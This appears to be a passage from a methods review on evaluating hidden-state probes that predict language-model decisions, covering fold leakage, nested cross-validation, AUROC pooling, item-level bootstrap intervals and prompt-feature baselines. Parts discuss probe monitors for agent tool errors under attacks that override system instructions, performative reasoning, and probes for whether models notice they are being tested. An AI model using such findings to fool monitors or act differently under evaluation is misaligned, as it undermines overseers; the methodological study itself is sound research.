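The method failed to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, with accuracy close to chance. The paper's explanation is that a probe can't supply knowledge the model lacks. This can't be a general limit, because the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did much better than chance on trivia questions. The paper also reports that probes do worse when the model's output is long, but its evidence is a very weak correlation of about −0.06 between output length and the probe's accuracy.

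### How much the reasoning changes

The studies so far mostly compare an early prediction with the final outcome. Boppana and colleagues instead followed the prediction through the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut each response off at many points and predicted its final answer in three ways. The first was the attention probe. The second was forced answering, which ends the reasoning early and makes the model answer immediately. The third was a monitor, a separate language model that read the partial reasoning and judged which answer, if any, it was heading towards.

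On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on.

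The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe improved and how fast the monitor did. A value near zero means the two improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the values were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux, which might partly explain why the probes started poorly on GPQA-Diamond. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave similar results, so the difference between the two sets of questions is probably real.

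Even on the easier questions, many answers were not settled from the start. The probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, while in the other 59 per cent it started lower or dipped at some point. For example, one question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model's text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

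Passages in which the model reconsidered or backtracked were about twice as common per step in the less confident responses, which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty. However, these passages did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied two models trained to forecast news events, such as where a court hearing will take place. They conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. Their main evidence comes from forcing the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, to answer immediately. This answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67 per cent of the main test questions, and on 64 and 56 per cent of two question sets from a different news source. Reasoning improved accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 points.

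Answers can change even when accuracy improves only slightly. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 per cent of the time and left it unchanged 72 per cent of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the model presumably switched to a different wrong answer. Sarfati and colleagues also found that the immediate answers were spread over several candidates, and that reasoning usually made the leading candidate more probable.

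Their probes predicted whether a forecast by the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, would turn out to be correct. A probe that read the hidden states at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76, and one that read them late in the reasoning did no better. When the researchers ran this model ten times on each question at a temperature of 0.2, its most common answer accounted for only 66 per cent of the runs on average. At higher temperatures the runs disagreed more, but accuracy stayed near 37 per cent up to a temperature of about 1.6. The prompt therefore seems to have largely determined this model's chance of being right, but often not which answer it gave.

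### Predictable or already decided?

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can make action decisions before visible reasoning begins, although they also use the weaker phrase "action tendency". Cox and colleagues write that models often determine their answer before the chain of thought. Both groups support their claims with probes and steering experiments. Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 correct responses for each model and task. For 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed in no more than 20 per cent of cases. It is therefore reasonable to say that, for most of these questions, the answer was available before the reasoning.

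A more cautious interpretation is that the early hidden state encodes a tendency, which the reasoning usually confirms but sometimes overturns. A high AUROC is compatible with this, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the prompt settles most requests, but for a share c of them the reasoning amounts to a fair coin toss between calling the tool and not calling it. Suppose also that calls and non-calls are equally common and that the probe reads these probabilities perfectly. The only pairs it can't put in order are those in which both the call and the non-call came from a coin toss. These make up c² of all pairs, and each counts half, so:

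AUROC = 1 − c²/2

If the reasoning settles one request in five, c is 0.2 and the AUROC is still 0.98. c can be as high as 0.32 with an AUROC of 0.95, and as high as 0.45 with an AUROC of 0.90. The tool-calling results are therefore compatible with the reasoning settling a substantial minority of requests. The limit is much lower for the anachronism results. For Gemma 2 9B, which had an AUROC of 0.999, c could be at most about 0.04. This is surprising because Cox and colleagues sampled the responses at a temperature of 0.7, so the reasoning could easily have varied between runs.

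Reasoning could change even those answers. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the models' correct reasoning so that it pointed to the opposite answer. On anachronisms, the models then changed their answer in 52 to 78 per cent of cases, although a probe could predict the original answers almost perfectly. The researchers describe the early answer as "held defeasibly". The models would rarely have written this misleading text themselves, so the experiment shows that reasoning can override the early answer but gives little evidence of how often it does so in normal use. The ellipsis test is also limited because it used only correct responses, which excluded every case in which reasoning had led the model to a wrong answer.

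The early state might also hold a cue that later influences the choice, but not the choice itself. In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, and the model did not make one. A probe that detected only the mismatch between the request and the tool would make the same prediction, even if the model decided what to do later, while reasoning. Such cues could be common in the BFCL set, which takes many of its requests from a collection where no tool fits.

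Cox and colleagues say something similar about their own directions. They doubt that a model has a feature meaning "my answer is yes", and think the probes pick up concepts such as implausibility, from which an observer can infer the answer. When they multiplied a direction for anachronisms by the model's output matrix, the highest-scoring tokens included "impossible". They accept calling such a concept the model's pre-committed answer when it is active for a particular question. That name is fair only if the model has already connected the concept to the answer it will give.

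Difficulty could play the same role as a cue. If a model tends to call a calculator for hard sums, a probe that detects how hard a sum looks will predict many of its calls. But difficulty won't explain every case, because one of the Llama models in Cheng and colleagues' study called the calculator almost regardless of need.

Repeated runs would separate these interpretations better than another probe would. For the weather assistant, a researcher could run each request 50 times from the last prompt token. If each request with a probe score of 0.7 led to a call in about 70 per cent of its runs, the score would be a forecast of a choice that was still open. If almost every request led to a call in nearly all runs or in nearly none, the prompt would effectively determine the choice. Forced answering would still be needed to show that the model could make the same choice without reasoning, because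 a model that adds ten numbers step by step may reach the same total in every run without having it at the start.

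## Scoring the probe on items it has not seen

Running one request 50 times gives 50 examples that share the same hidden state at the last prompt token. If these examples are split between the training and test data, the probe is tested on a state it was trained on. A dataset with several versions of one question has a weaker form of this problem. To interpret a held-out score, readers therefore need to know whether the researcher held out single examples or whole items.

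### Recognising items instead of predicting choices

Suppose a researcher runs each of 200 requests ten times, which gives 2,000 examples. Half of the requests produce a "yes" in 90 per cent of runs and the other half in 10 per cent, so about half of the examples are labelled "yes". All ten runs of a request share one hidden state.

Suppose also that the hidden state identifies the request but contains no general information about the choice. A linear probe with 2,048 weights can memorise a score for each of the 200 states. If the researcher splits the 2,000 examples into five folds at random, about eight of a request's ten examples are in the training data when the probe scores the other two. The probe can then act as a lookup table, giving those two the label that most of the eight had.

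The lookup table scores very well. About 90 per cent of the "yes" examples come from requests that mostly produce "yes", and about 90 per cent of the "no" examples come from requests that mostly produce "no". A random pair of one "yes" and one "no" is therefore in the right order with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and in the wrong order with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In the remaining 18 per cent of pairs, both examples come from the same kind of request and tie, so:

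AUROC = 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90

If the researcher instead assigns whole requests to folds, the probe is tested only on states from requests it was not trained on. Memorising the training states no longer helps, and the AUROC falls to 0.50.

Apart from luck in the sample, 0.90 is also the highest AUROC any probe reading this state can reach, just as the limit was 0.80 for requests with call probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A probe that detects a real, general sign of the choice would therefore also score 0.90. Under random row splits, the worst and best possible probes get the same score, and only grouping the items distinguishes them.

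Greedy decoding makes this worse. All ten runs would normally give the same answer, and the lookup table would reach an AUROC of 1.

### Cases where grouping changed the score

Leakage raises the score in the example above because two runs of the same request usually share a label, but it lowers the score when related examples have opposite labels. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect conflicts between a passage and what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned in training. The probes' training data came from NQ-Swap, which pairs each question with its original passage and with a copy in which a different name or date replaces the right answer. When the rows were split at random, the probe at layer 8 had a held-out accuracy of 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping both versions of each question on the same side of the split raised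 the accuracy to 0.56.

The accuracy fell below chance because most test rows had a near copy in the training data with the opposite label. If the probe has memorised that the altered version of a question is a conflict, it wrongly labels the original a conflict too, because the two versions produce almost the same hidden state. With an 80/20 split, about four in five test rows have their partner in the training data. A probe that always copied the partner's label, and guessed when there was no partner, would have an accuracy of 0.10. Anyone who checks for leakage only when a score looks too good would miss this case. At a layer with a weak real signal, the signal and the leakage could cancel out and leave an unremarkable score.

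Related examples can also be different questions about the same subject. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied ScientistQA, which asks a model to choose between two scientists using clues such as their awards and education. Several questions can concern the same person. One detector they tested, a small nonlinear neural network, reads hidden states to predict whether the model's answer is right. On questions where Llama-3.1-8B knew the relevant facts, the detector's AUROC was 0.904 when the questions were split at random and 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split. A model that knows a scientist well probably answers most questions about that scientist correctly, so recognising the person would help the detector.

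The size of this gap is uncertain. The text beside the comparison gives the grouped score as 0.730, not 0.765. Tong and colleagues also point out that the random score comes from single test sets, while the grouped score comes from five-fold cross-validation. Still, a gap of 0.14 or more is too large to ignore.

Their own detector removes influential words from the question and measures how the model's preference between the two answers changes. It was much less sensitive to the split, scoring 0.917 with a random split and 0.908 with a grouped one on the same questions. The amount of leakage can therefore depend on the detector, even when the data is the same.

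Exact duplicates are easier to find. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models on random subsets of data and trained a probe to tell which copy a hidden state came from. The AUROC was suspiciously close to 1. Averaging the hidden states over short or formulaic responses had produced bit-for-bit identical vectors, and ordinary cross-validation had put some of these duplicates on both sides of the split. When Zolfaghari kept each cluster of duplicates in one fold, the AUROC was still between about 0.99 and 1.00, so the leak did not explain the high score. Fine-tuning itself had changed the hidden states in a way that a linear probe could detect.

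### Cases where grouping hardly mattered

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and, in some versions, replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Their probe predicts whether the text contains such an error, which is a property of the input and not the model's next choice. Every problem appears in a clean version and at least one corrupted version. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC at the best layer by at most 0.003, and every score was above 0.99 either way.

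In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a model's chain of thought and let the model continue from there. Their probes predict whether the continuation ignores the altered step, corrects it or follows it to a wrong answer. One question could supply up to 15 continuations, but grouping by question changed the accuracy by less than two percentage points. In Zolfaghari's main experiment, the probe separates models fine-tuned on correct answers from models fine-tuned on wrong ones. Grouping by question lowered its AUROC by at most 0.0192.

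Leakage can change a score substantially only if the hidden states of one item are easy to tell apart from those of other items and the label of one example helps predict the label of a related one. ScientistQA probably meets both conditions for a network that takes thousands of coordinates as input. The word-removal detector uses only 127 features, many of which measure the response to missing words, so its input contains less information that could identify a person. Jia and Mu used the hidden states around the altered step, where two continuations of one question can differ a lot, and compressed them to 128 numbers before fitting a probe.

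Even when both conditions hold, leakage matters little if a general signal already separates the classes. This is probably why grouping made no difference in Goel and colleagues' comparison. Their clean and corrupted versions have opposite labels, like Yen's pairs, so leakage could have lowered the score. But at the best layer, the error was so easy to detect that the probe could succeed without memorising anything. A comparison at a weaker layer might have given a different result. When two scores are both close to 1, their agreement is also weak evidence of how much the same data would leak in a harder task.

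Esakkiraja and colleagues stratified their five tool-calling folds by label but did not group them by source query. Their folds are sound if every request in When2Call has its own source query. If the benchmark contains several versions of one query, near copies could fall on both sides of the split. When the versions differ only in wording, the model would usually behave the same way on each, so leakage would raise the AUROC. Leakage would lower it if one version lacks the only tool that fits the query, because removing that tool would often turn a call into a non-call. Their early AUROCs of 0.90 and above could therefore be slightly too high or slightly too low. Tracing each request to its source and repeating the analysis with grouped folds would show whether leakage affected them.

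### Fitting and choosing within the training folds

Grouping keeps copies of the test items out of the training data. The test items can still influence the probe through the choices a researcher makes along the way. The full out-of-fold procedure closes this route too:

1. Assign items to five folds, keeping all examples of an item together and the balance of labels as even as possible.
2. Set one fold aside. Divide the items in the other four into inner folds, and use these to choose the layer and the penalty on the weights.
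3. With these settings, fit the scaling, any dimension reduction and the probe on all four training folds.
4. Apply the fitted steps, unchanged, to the fold set aside, and save its scores.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside in turn.

The means and standard deviations used for scaling should come from the training folds alone. The same applies to principal component analysis, which replaces thousands of coordinates with the few directions along which the hidden states vary most. Tong and colleagues fit both steps on the training folds. Fitting them on all the data usually leaks little information from the held-out items, because neither step uses the labels, but using only the training folds avoids the risk.

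Using the labels to select coordinates can inflate the score far more. Suppose a researcher has 100 hidden states of pure noise, 50 for each label. Among 2,048 coordinates, the 20 that differ most between the labels will each differ by about 0.6 standard deviations by chance. If the researcher picks these 20 using all the data and then cross-validates the probe, the test folds contain the same chance differences, and the AUROC comes out at around 0.9. Picking the coordinates afresh within each set of training folds brings it back to 0.5.

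Choosing the best layer also inflates the score, though less. With 100 calls and 100 non-calls, the AUROC of a worthless probe has a standard error of about 0.04. If a researcher tries worthless probes on 28 layers and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 0.58 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still large enough to turn a null result into a weak positive one. Goel and colleagues chose the best layer for their main results on the same folds they used to compute the score. This can't have made much difference to their results, since the scores were close to 1 and varied little from fold to fold, but it would matter more for a probe that scored 0.60.

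The inner loop prevents this problem because the fold used for scoring is not used to choose the layer and penalty. For the weather assistant with 200 requests, each outer fold holds 40, which leaves 160 for training, split into four inner folds of 40. Three penalties at each of 28 layers make 84 settings, so the inner loops need 84 × 4 × 5 = 1,680 fits, plus one final fit per outer fold. This takes little compute because logistic regressions on a few hundred examples are fast.

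The inner folds must also keep items together. Otherwise, the researcher may choose the layer where the probe memorises best or, with opposite labels, avoid a good layer. Yen concludes that accuracy under a leaky split can't be used to choose a layer.

Nested selection evaluates a whole procedure, including the choice of layer, so different outer folds may use different layers. Researchers should report which ones, because a choice that changes from layer 9 to layer 24 between folds suggests that no layer is clearly best. Fixing the layer and penalty in advance is simpler and equally valid. Plotting the score at every layer also requires no inner loop, as long as researchers don't present the highest score as the result.

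### Combining the folds into one AUROC

Five folds produce five probes, each with its own weights and constant. Computing a single AUROC from their pooled scores treats the scores as if they came from one probe. Suppose the first fold has scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for two calls and 0.7 and 0.6 for two non-calls, while the second has 0.5 and 0.4 for calls and 0.3 and 0.2 for non-calls. Each fold has an AUROC of 1, but when the scores are pooled, both calls from the second fold score below both non-calls from the first. That puts 4 of the 16 pairs in the wrong order and lowers the AUROC to 0.75.

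Pooling can also produce a systematic error. Suppose 50 of 100 requests led to calls, and a researcher tests each request with a probe trained on the other 99. The probe ignores the test request and outputs the share of calls in its training data. If the test request led to a call, 49 of the other 99 did too, so the score is 0.495. If it did not, 50 of the others did, so the score is 0.505. Every call scores below every non-call, so the pooled AUROC is 0, even though the probe contains no information.

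This error disappears with five folds that have the same balance of labels. Grouped folds can't always be balanced this way, because all of an item's examples must stay in the same fold. A fold with more calls than average leaves fewer for training, which tends to lower the scores on that fold, so a weak probe may look worse than it is.

The solution is to compare only scores from the same probe. A researcher can compute the AUROC within each fold and then average the results, weighting each fold by its number of pairs that contain one call and one non-call. This also matches practice better, since an alarm would use a single probe. However, small folds give noisy values, and a fold with only one label has no AUROC. If the pooled and averaged AUROCs differ noticeably, the probes' scores are not on a common scale.

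### Confidence intervals that resample items

The 2,000 examples from 200 requests look like a lot of data. For a worthless probe and 1,000 independent examples of each label, the standard error of the AUROC would be:

√((1,000 + 1,000 + 1) / (12 × 1,000 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.013

But the ten examples of a request have the same score and mostly the same label, so they are far from independent. Sharing a score increases the standard error by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of examples per request and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two examples of the same request. Here m is 10 and ρ is 0.64, so the factor is 2.6 and the true standard error is about 0.034.

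Treating the examples as independent can make a lucky score appear significant. If a probe with no predictive power scored 0.56 by luck, an interval calculated this way would run from about 0.535 to 0.585 and exclude chance. The correct interval, from about 0.49 to 0.63, includes chance.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without such a formula, by resampling the data. The researcher draws 200 requests at random from the 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then computes the AUROC on all the examples of the drawn requests, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

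The out-of-fold scores should stay fixed during resampling, because dividing a resampled dataset into new folds could put copies of one request on both sides of a split and bring back the leak. With the scores fixed, the interval reflects chance variation in the test items but not how much the probe would change with different training data. Repeating the cross-validation with new fold assignments shows part of that second kind of variation, but it doesn't add any items to a small dataset. Tong and colleagues used three assignments.

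When few examples share an item, resampling items is unnecessary but harmless, because it gives nearly the same interval as resampling individual examples. In one of Yen's tests, 67 positive examples came from biographies of 63 different people. The interval was 0.866 to 0.939 when resampling people and 0.863 to 0.940 when resampling individual examples.

### A grouped design for predicting tool errors

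*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) applies most of this procedure to models that use tools. Three models attempted 96 multi-step tasks under normal conditions and under three kinds of attack. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark covering office work, banking, travel and messaging. The label for each step is whether the model's action was wrong compared with the benchmark's reference. The study therefore doesn't predict whether a model will call a tool, but its design would suit that question equally well.

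An item is one task. All steps of a task, under all four conditions, go into the same fold. The three models use the same assignment of tasks to folds. An attacked task is largely a copy of the normal one, so if the two were in different folds, a probe trained on the normal version could recognise the task under attack.

The probe reads the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model writes the tool call. Bhandari and Lingthep always use the last layer and a fixed penalty, so they need no inner loop to choose them. The last layer is debatable because the hidden state there is already close to the model's next token. They fit the scaling on the training tasks only and train the probe only on normal conditions. They give the rarer label extra weight and each task equal total weight, so that long tasks don't dominate.

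They fit a separate probe for each step number. When too few training tasks reach a step, or when all its examples have the same label, they use a probe trained on all steps together. This fallback supplied 384 of the 4,147 predictions.

The intervals come from resampling whole tasks 10,000 times. The tests comparing the probe with simpler measures of uncertainty randomly swapped the two methods' scores for all records of a task at once, also 10,000 times. After correction for multiple tests, 6 of 72 comparisons were significant, all in favour of the simpler measures. All 6 involve one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, under an attack that overrides its system instructions. The probe's AUROC was 0.431 there, compared with 0.758 for the average entropy of the tool-call tokens, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities were. Bootstrap intervals that hold jointly for all 72 comparisons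 excluded a difference of zero in 22 of them. With only 96 tasks, the conclusion depends noticeably on the statistical method, even though both methods keep each task's records together.

The analysis may put the probe at a disadvantage because each reported AUROC appears to cover all records of a model under one condition. It would then rank scores from many separately fitted probes against each other, across different folds and step numbers. The folds were shuffled without balancing the labels, which could make the scores even less comparable. Entropy avoids this problem because it needs no fitting and has the same scale everywhere. Leaving out the fallback predictions barely changed the probe's result under the override attack (0.428 instead of 0.431), but the remaining scores still come from different probes. Computing the AUROC within each fold and step would be fairer, though many of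 these groups would be very small.

### What different items can still share

Grouping ensures that no item appears on both sides of the split, but two items on opposite sides can still come from the same template. Goel and colleagues generated their 500 problems from 12 template functions, which fill in numbers such as prices and rates. When they hold out a problem, the probe has still trained on many others with almost the same wording. For the weather assistant, "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" and "Will it rain in Oslo on Friday?" would count as different items, but a probe that had learned the pattern from one could classify the other without learning anything more.

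A test for a general signal has to hold out the shared feature itself. Goel and colleagues did this for error type, training on four types, such as answers that were off by one or ten times too large, and testing on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every case, which is better evidence for a general signal than the grouped folds provide. They did not hold out whole templates this way.

Jia and Mu's labels show how a feature common to all items can inflate a probe's accuracy. They altered the reasoning with several strategies, such as adding a confident wrong claim or reversing a conclusion. Their first labelling rule searched for keywords, but some strategies inserted those keywords, so a probe could do well by recognising the strategy. After they replaced the rule with a language model's judgement, accuracy on the same hidden states fell from 99.9 to 75.0 per cent. Grouping by question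 could not have revealed the problem, because the same strategies appear in every fold.

Zolfaghari's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions, and this result held when the data were grouped by question. On reworded versions of 106 questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on surface wording. However, the probes for four of the five models scored above 0.99 on a completely different set of exam questions, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Zolfaghari also notes that the original computing environment was lost, so the fine-tuned models in the rewording test may have had different settings. The rewording may therefore explain only part of the drop.

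Topics and writers raise the same problem. If one person wrote most of the requests that need a forecast and another wrote most of those that don't, the probe can use writing style to predict the label in every fold. How to group the items depends on the claim. An alarm that will serve the same users every day can reasonably learn their habits, so holding out requests is enough. A claim about new users requires holding out users, and a claim about tool calls in general requires holding out topics and tools.

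Tong and colleagues' results suggest that splitting the data by person predicts performance on new topics better than splitting it at random. They trained the hidden-state detector on questions about scientists and tested it on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. It scored 0.753 on one test set and 0.677 on another. These sets have a different mix of questions from ScientistQA, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but both are much closer to the 0.73 to 0.77 from person-grouped splits than to the 0.904 from random splits.

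Broader groups leave less independent data. If Goel and colleagues held out whole templates, each of five folds would contain two or three templates, and they would have to compute confidence intervals by resampling 12 templates instead of 500 problems. Generating thousands more problems from the same templates would not make those intervals much narrower.

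## Checking what the probe could be reading instead of the decision

Suppose the weather assistant calls its service for 80 of 100 requests that contain the word "tomorrow" and for 20 of 100 that don't. A classifier that only checks for this word has an AUROC of 0.80, even on held-out requests, and regrouping the folds won't lower it. A probe with the same score may be detecting only the word in the hidden state. Researchers therefore compare the probe with simpler predictors and repeat the test under conditions where particular shortcuts no longer predict the choice.

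### Guessing, shuffled labels and control tasks

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied a choice that suits such comparisons, because they built every prompt from known parts. They put one instruction in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a contradictory one in the user's message. For example, one asks for a reply in JSON and the other for plain English. The probe predicts whether the model will follow the system or the user, and a program checks which instruction it followed. The benchmark has 41 such conflicts, and either instruction can go in the system message. With five styles of wording for each message and 50 tasks, this gives 102,500 conflict prompts per model.

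Llama-3.1-8B followed the system in 10 per cent of conflict trials, so the majority-class baseline, which always predicts "user", would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The team therefore used equal numbers of both outcomes. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, which is 0.5 for any probe that always gives the same answer.

To check the procedure for faults, the researcher shuffles the labels, assigning outcomes to examples at random, and repeats all the training and scoring. The probe then has nothing to learn, so a score above chance reveals a fault, such as scoring the probe on its own training data. Balp-Straffon and colleagues got accuracies of 0.494 to 0.498 in three shuffles, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But shuffling also breaks the link between the outcome and the prompt. A probe that detects only the word "tomorrow" would fall to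 0.5 as well, so this control can't rule out prompt features.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The equivalent control for a decision probe gives each item one random label, shared by all its examples. With a random row split, a probe that memorises requests can score well above chance on these labels. Shuffling labels example by example would miss this leak. With item-grouped folds, a probe should score about 0.5 on both kinds of random label.

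### Predicting the choice from prompt attributes

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained a logistic regression whose inputs recorded only the conflict, the style of each message, and which instruction was in the system message. This attribute classifier, which had no access to the text or the hidden state, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.800 on Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares it with three linear probes, each at its best layer. The adjusted mean difference multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which gives less weight to directions that vary a lot among examples with the same label.

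| Model | Attributes only | Mean difference | Logistic regression | Adjusted mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The team emphasises the 17-point margin between accuracies of 0.97 and 0.80, but the margin depends heavily on the type of probe. The plain mean difference beats the attribute classifier by at most about one point on any model. For Llama, the logistic regression's 12-point margin is the safer figure, because the team mentions cross-validation only for that probe and doesn't name the probe used in the shuffled-label test.

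The Llama probes read the last prompt token, but the best Qwen score comes from the last generated token and the best gpt-oss score from the first generated token. By then the model has written all or part of its answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting the opening brace of a JSON reply. These two scores are therefore not evidence that a probe can predict the choice before the model starts to answer.

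The attribute classifier is also weaker than it could be, because it adds up the effects of the attributes and can't represent combinations. Suppose a model always chooses English over Spanish and plain text over JSON, wherever the instructions appear. It follows the system message when that message asks for English or plain text, and the user message otherwise. Neither the type of conflict nor which of its two instructions is in the system message predicts the choice on its own, so a logistic regression without combined features gives every prompt a probability of one half. A lookup table of the combinations would be right every time. The hidden state can encode the combination too, so a probe could beat the attribute classifier by a wide margin using only prompt attributes.

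One sign that this happens is that, for Qwen and gpt-oss, probes trained and tested at the end of the system message, before the user's message, also scored well. At that point the hidden state can reflect only the system message, whose wording identifies both the conflict and which side of it the system message supports. A fairer baseline would predict each outcome from how often the model followed the system message in the other 49 tasks with the same conflict, arrangement and styles.

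### Text classifiers and the model's own output

When the prompts don't come from known parts, a text classifier can replace the attribute list. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a simple way to build one on the same folds as the probe. A logistic regression predicts the label from each prompt's word counts, weighted so that words found in most prompts count less (TF-IDF). The paper also tests adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone, and uses the best of these as the baseline.

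Kazei similarly compared the refusal probe with the strongest of four prompt baselines. The probe's accuracy was 7.4 points higher on Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 points higher on Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points higher on Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama margin is within the variation between folds. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because it uses the best of up to 29 layers but only four baselines. Qwen refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of these questions name a year. When Kazei compared refusals only with wrong answers to other such questions, Qwen's margin rose to 9.6 points, so the year can't explain the margin.

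*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before deciding, a probe on the hidden state before the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for a text classifier based on word counts, which is too close to count as a difference. In a version fine-tuned to answer immediately, the probe reached 0.997, which is unsurprising because the choice was one token away, while the text classifier reached only 0.621. The model computed this choice from the prompt alone, yet word counts could hardly predict it. A probe that beats a text classifier has therefore found something the classifier missed, but this may still be a feature of the prompt.

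Another baseline is the model's own output probabilities, which show whether the probe adds information beyond the model's output. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that decide, for example, whether an agent should declare a task complete. Its probes predict whether the agent's last step worked, which is a fact about the input rather than the model's decision. On descriptions of phone screens, the probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for the model's probability of declaring the task complete and 0.59 for a text classifier. In the two other domains, both the probes and the text classifier scored 1.00, because failed steps left obvious traces such as the message "Nothing happens." When a probe predicts the model's decision, the output-probability baseline is useful mainly if the choice is not the next token.

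### Removing prompt length

A researcher who suspects that a probe is reading one feature can try to remove that feature from the hidden states. Di Cicco tried this with prompt length in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, where length alone predicted, with an AUROC of 0.657, whether Qwen3-4B's program would pass its tests. Using only the training data, he fitted a straight line for each of the 2,560 coordinates to predict its value from the number of prompt tokens. He then subtracted these predictions from the training and test states and trained a new probe on the residuals. For example, if a coordinate averages 1.0 for 300-token prompts and rises by 0.002 per token, the prediction for 500 tokens is 1.4, so an actual value of 1.7 leaves a residual of 0.3.

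Residualising lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. The drop of 0.039 is only a rough measure of how much of the signal was due to length. If harder problems have longer descriptions, the subtraction also removes some information about difficulty. And because it removes only linear relationships, a coordinate that is high for both very short and very long prompts would still carry information about length. To check this, Di Cicco fitted three nonlinear models to length alone. None scored above 0.657, so leftover information about length could not produce 0.842 by itself.

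The control covers only length, though. The tasks come in three levels of difficulty, and the paper has no baseline that predicts correctness from the level or the wording of the problem. Di Cicco also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so a probe might partly predict which programs are too long to finish. The probe is also trained to predict whether the answer is correct rather than which choice the model will make.

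### Directions with no information about the label

Noël's *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* examines probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model registers that someone is testing it. The label is again a property of the prompt. Researchers subtract the average hidden state for prompts about ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test, then check how well the resulting direction separates "testing" from "deployment" prompts in a different set of 400. In that set, the "testing" prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier that uses only word counts separates them with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" in one group and "write" in the other. Prompt length alone gives 0.595. Noël points out that comparing the classifier with the direction isn't fair, because the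 classifier trains on these labels and the direction doesn't. But the classifier's score means that any direction related to the format of a prompt can score well.

The published score also makes worthless directions look better than they are. It takes the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at every layer, ignoring the sign, and reports the largest. To find out what a direction without content would score, Noël used a direction that Manek (2026) had released. It comes from 204 questions, each in two versions with different answer letters. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the hidden states for the two versions of question i, the control direction is:

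d = (1/204) · Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Setting every sᵢ to +1 gives the original direction. The control sets each sᵢ to +1 or −1 at random, which keeps the same prompts and calculations but removes any consistent meaning from the direction. Unlike the usual shuffled-label test, this control still scores the direction against the true labels.

These content-free directions reached, on average, 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores across four models and two prompt formats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.69, while the content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. Noël concludes that this measurement can't establish that the models are aware of tests, but doesn't conclude that they are unaware.

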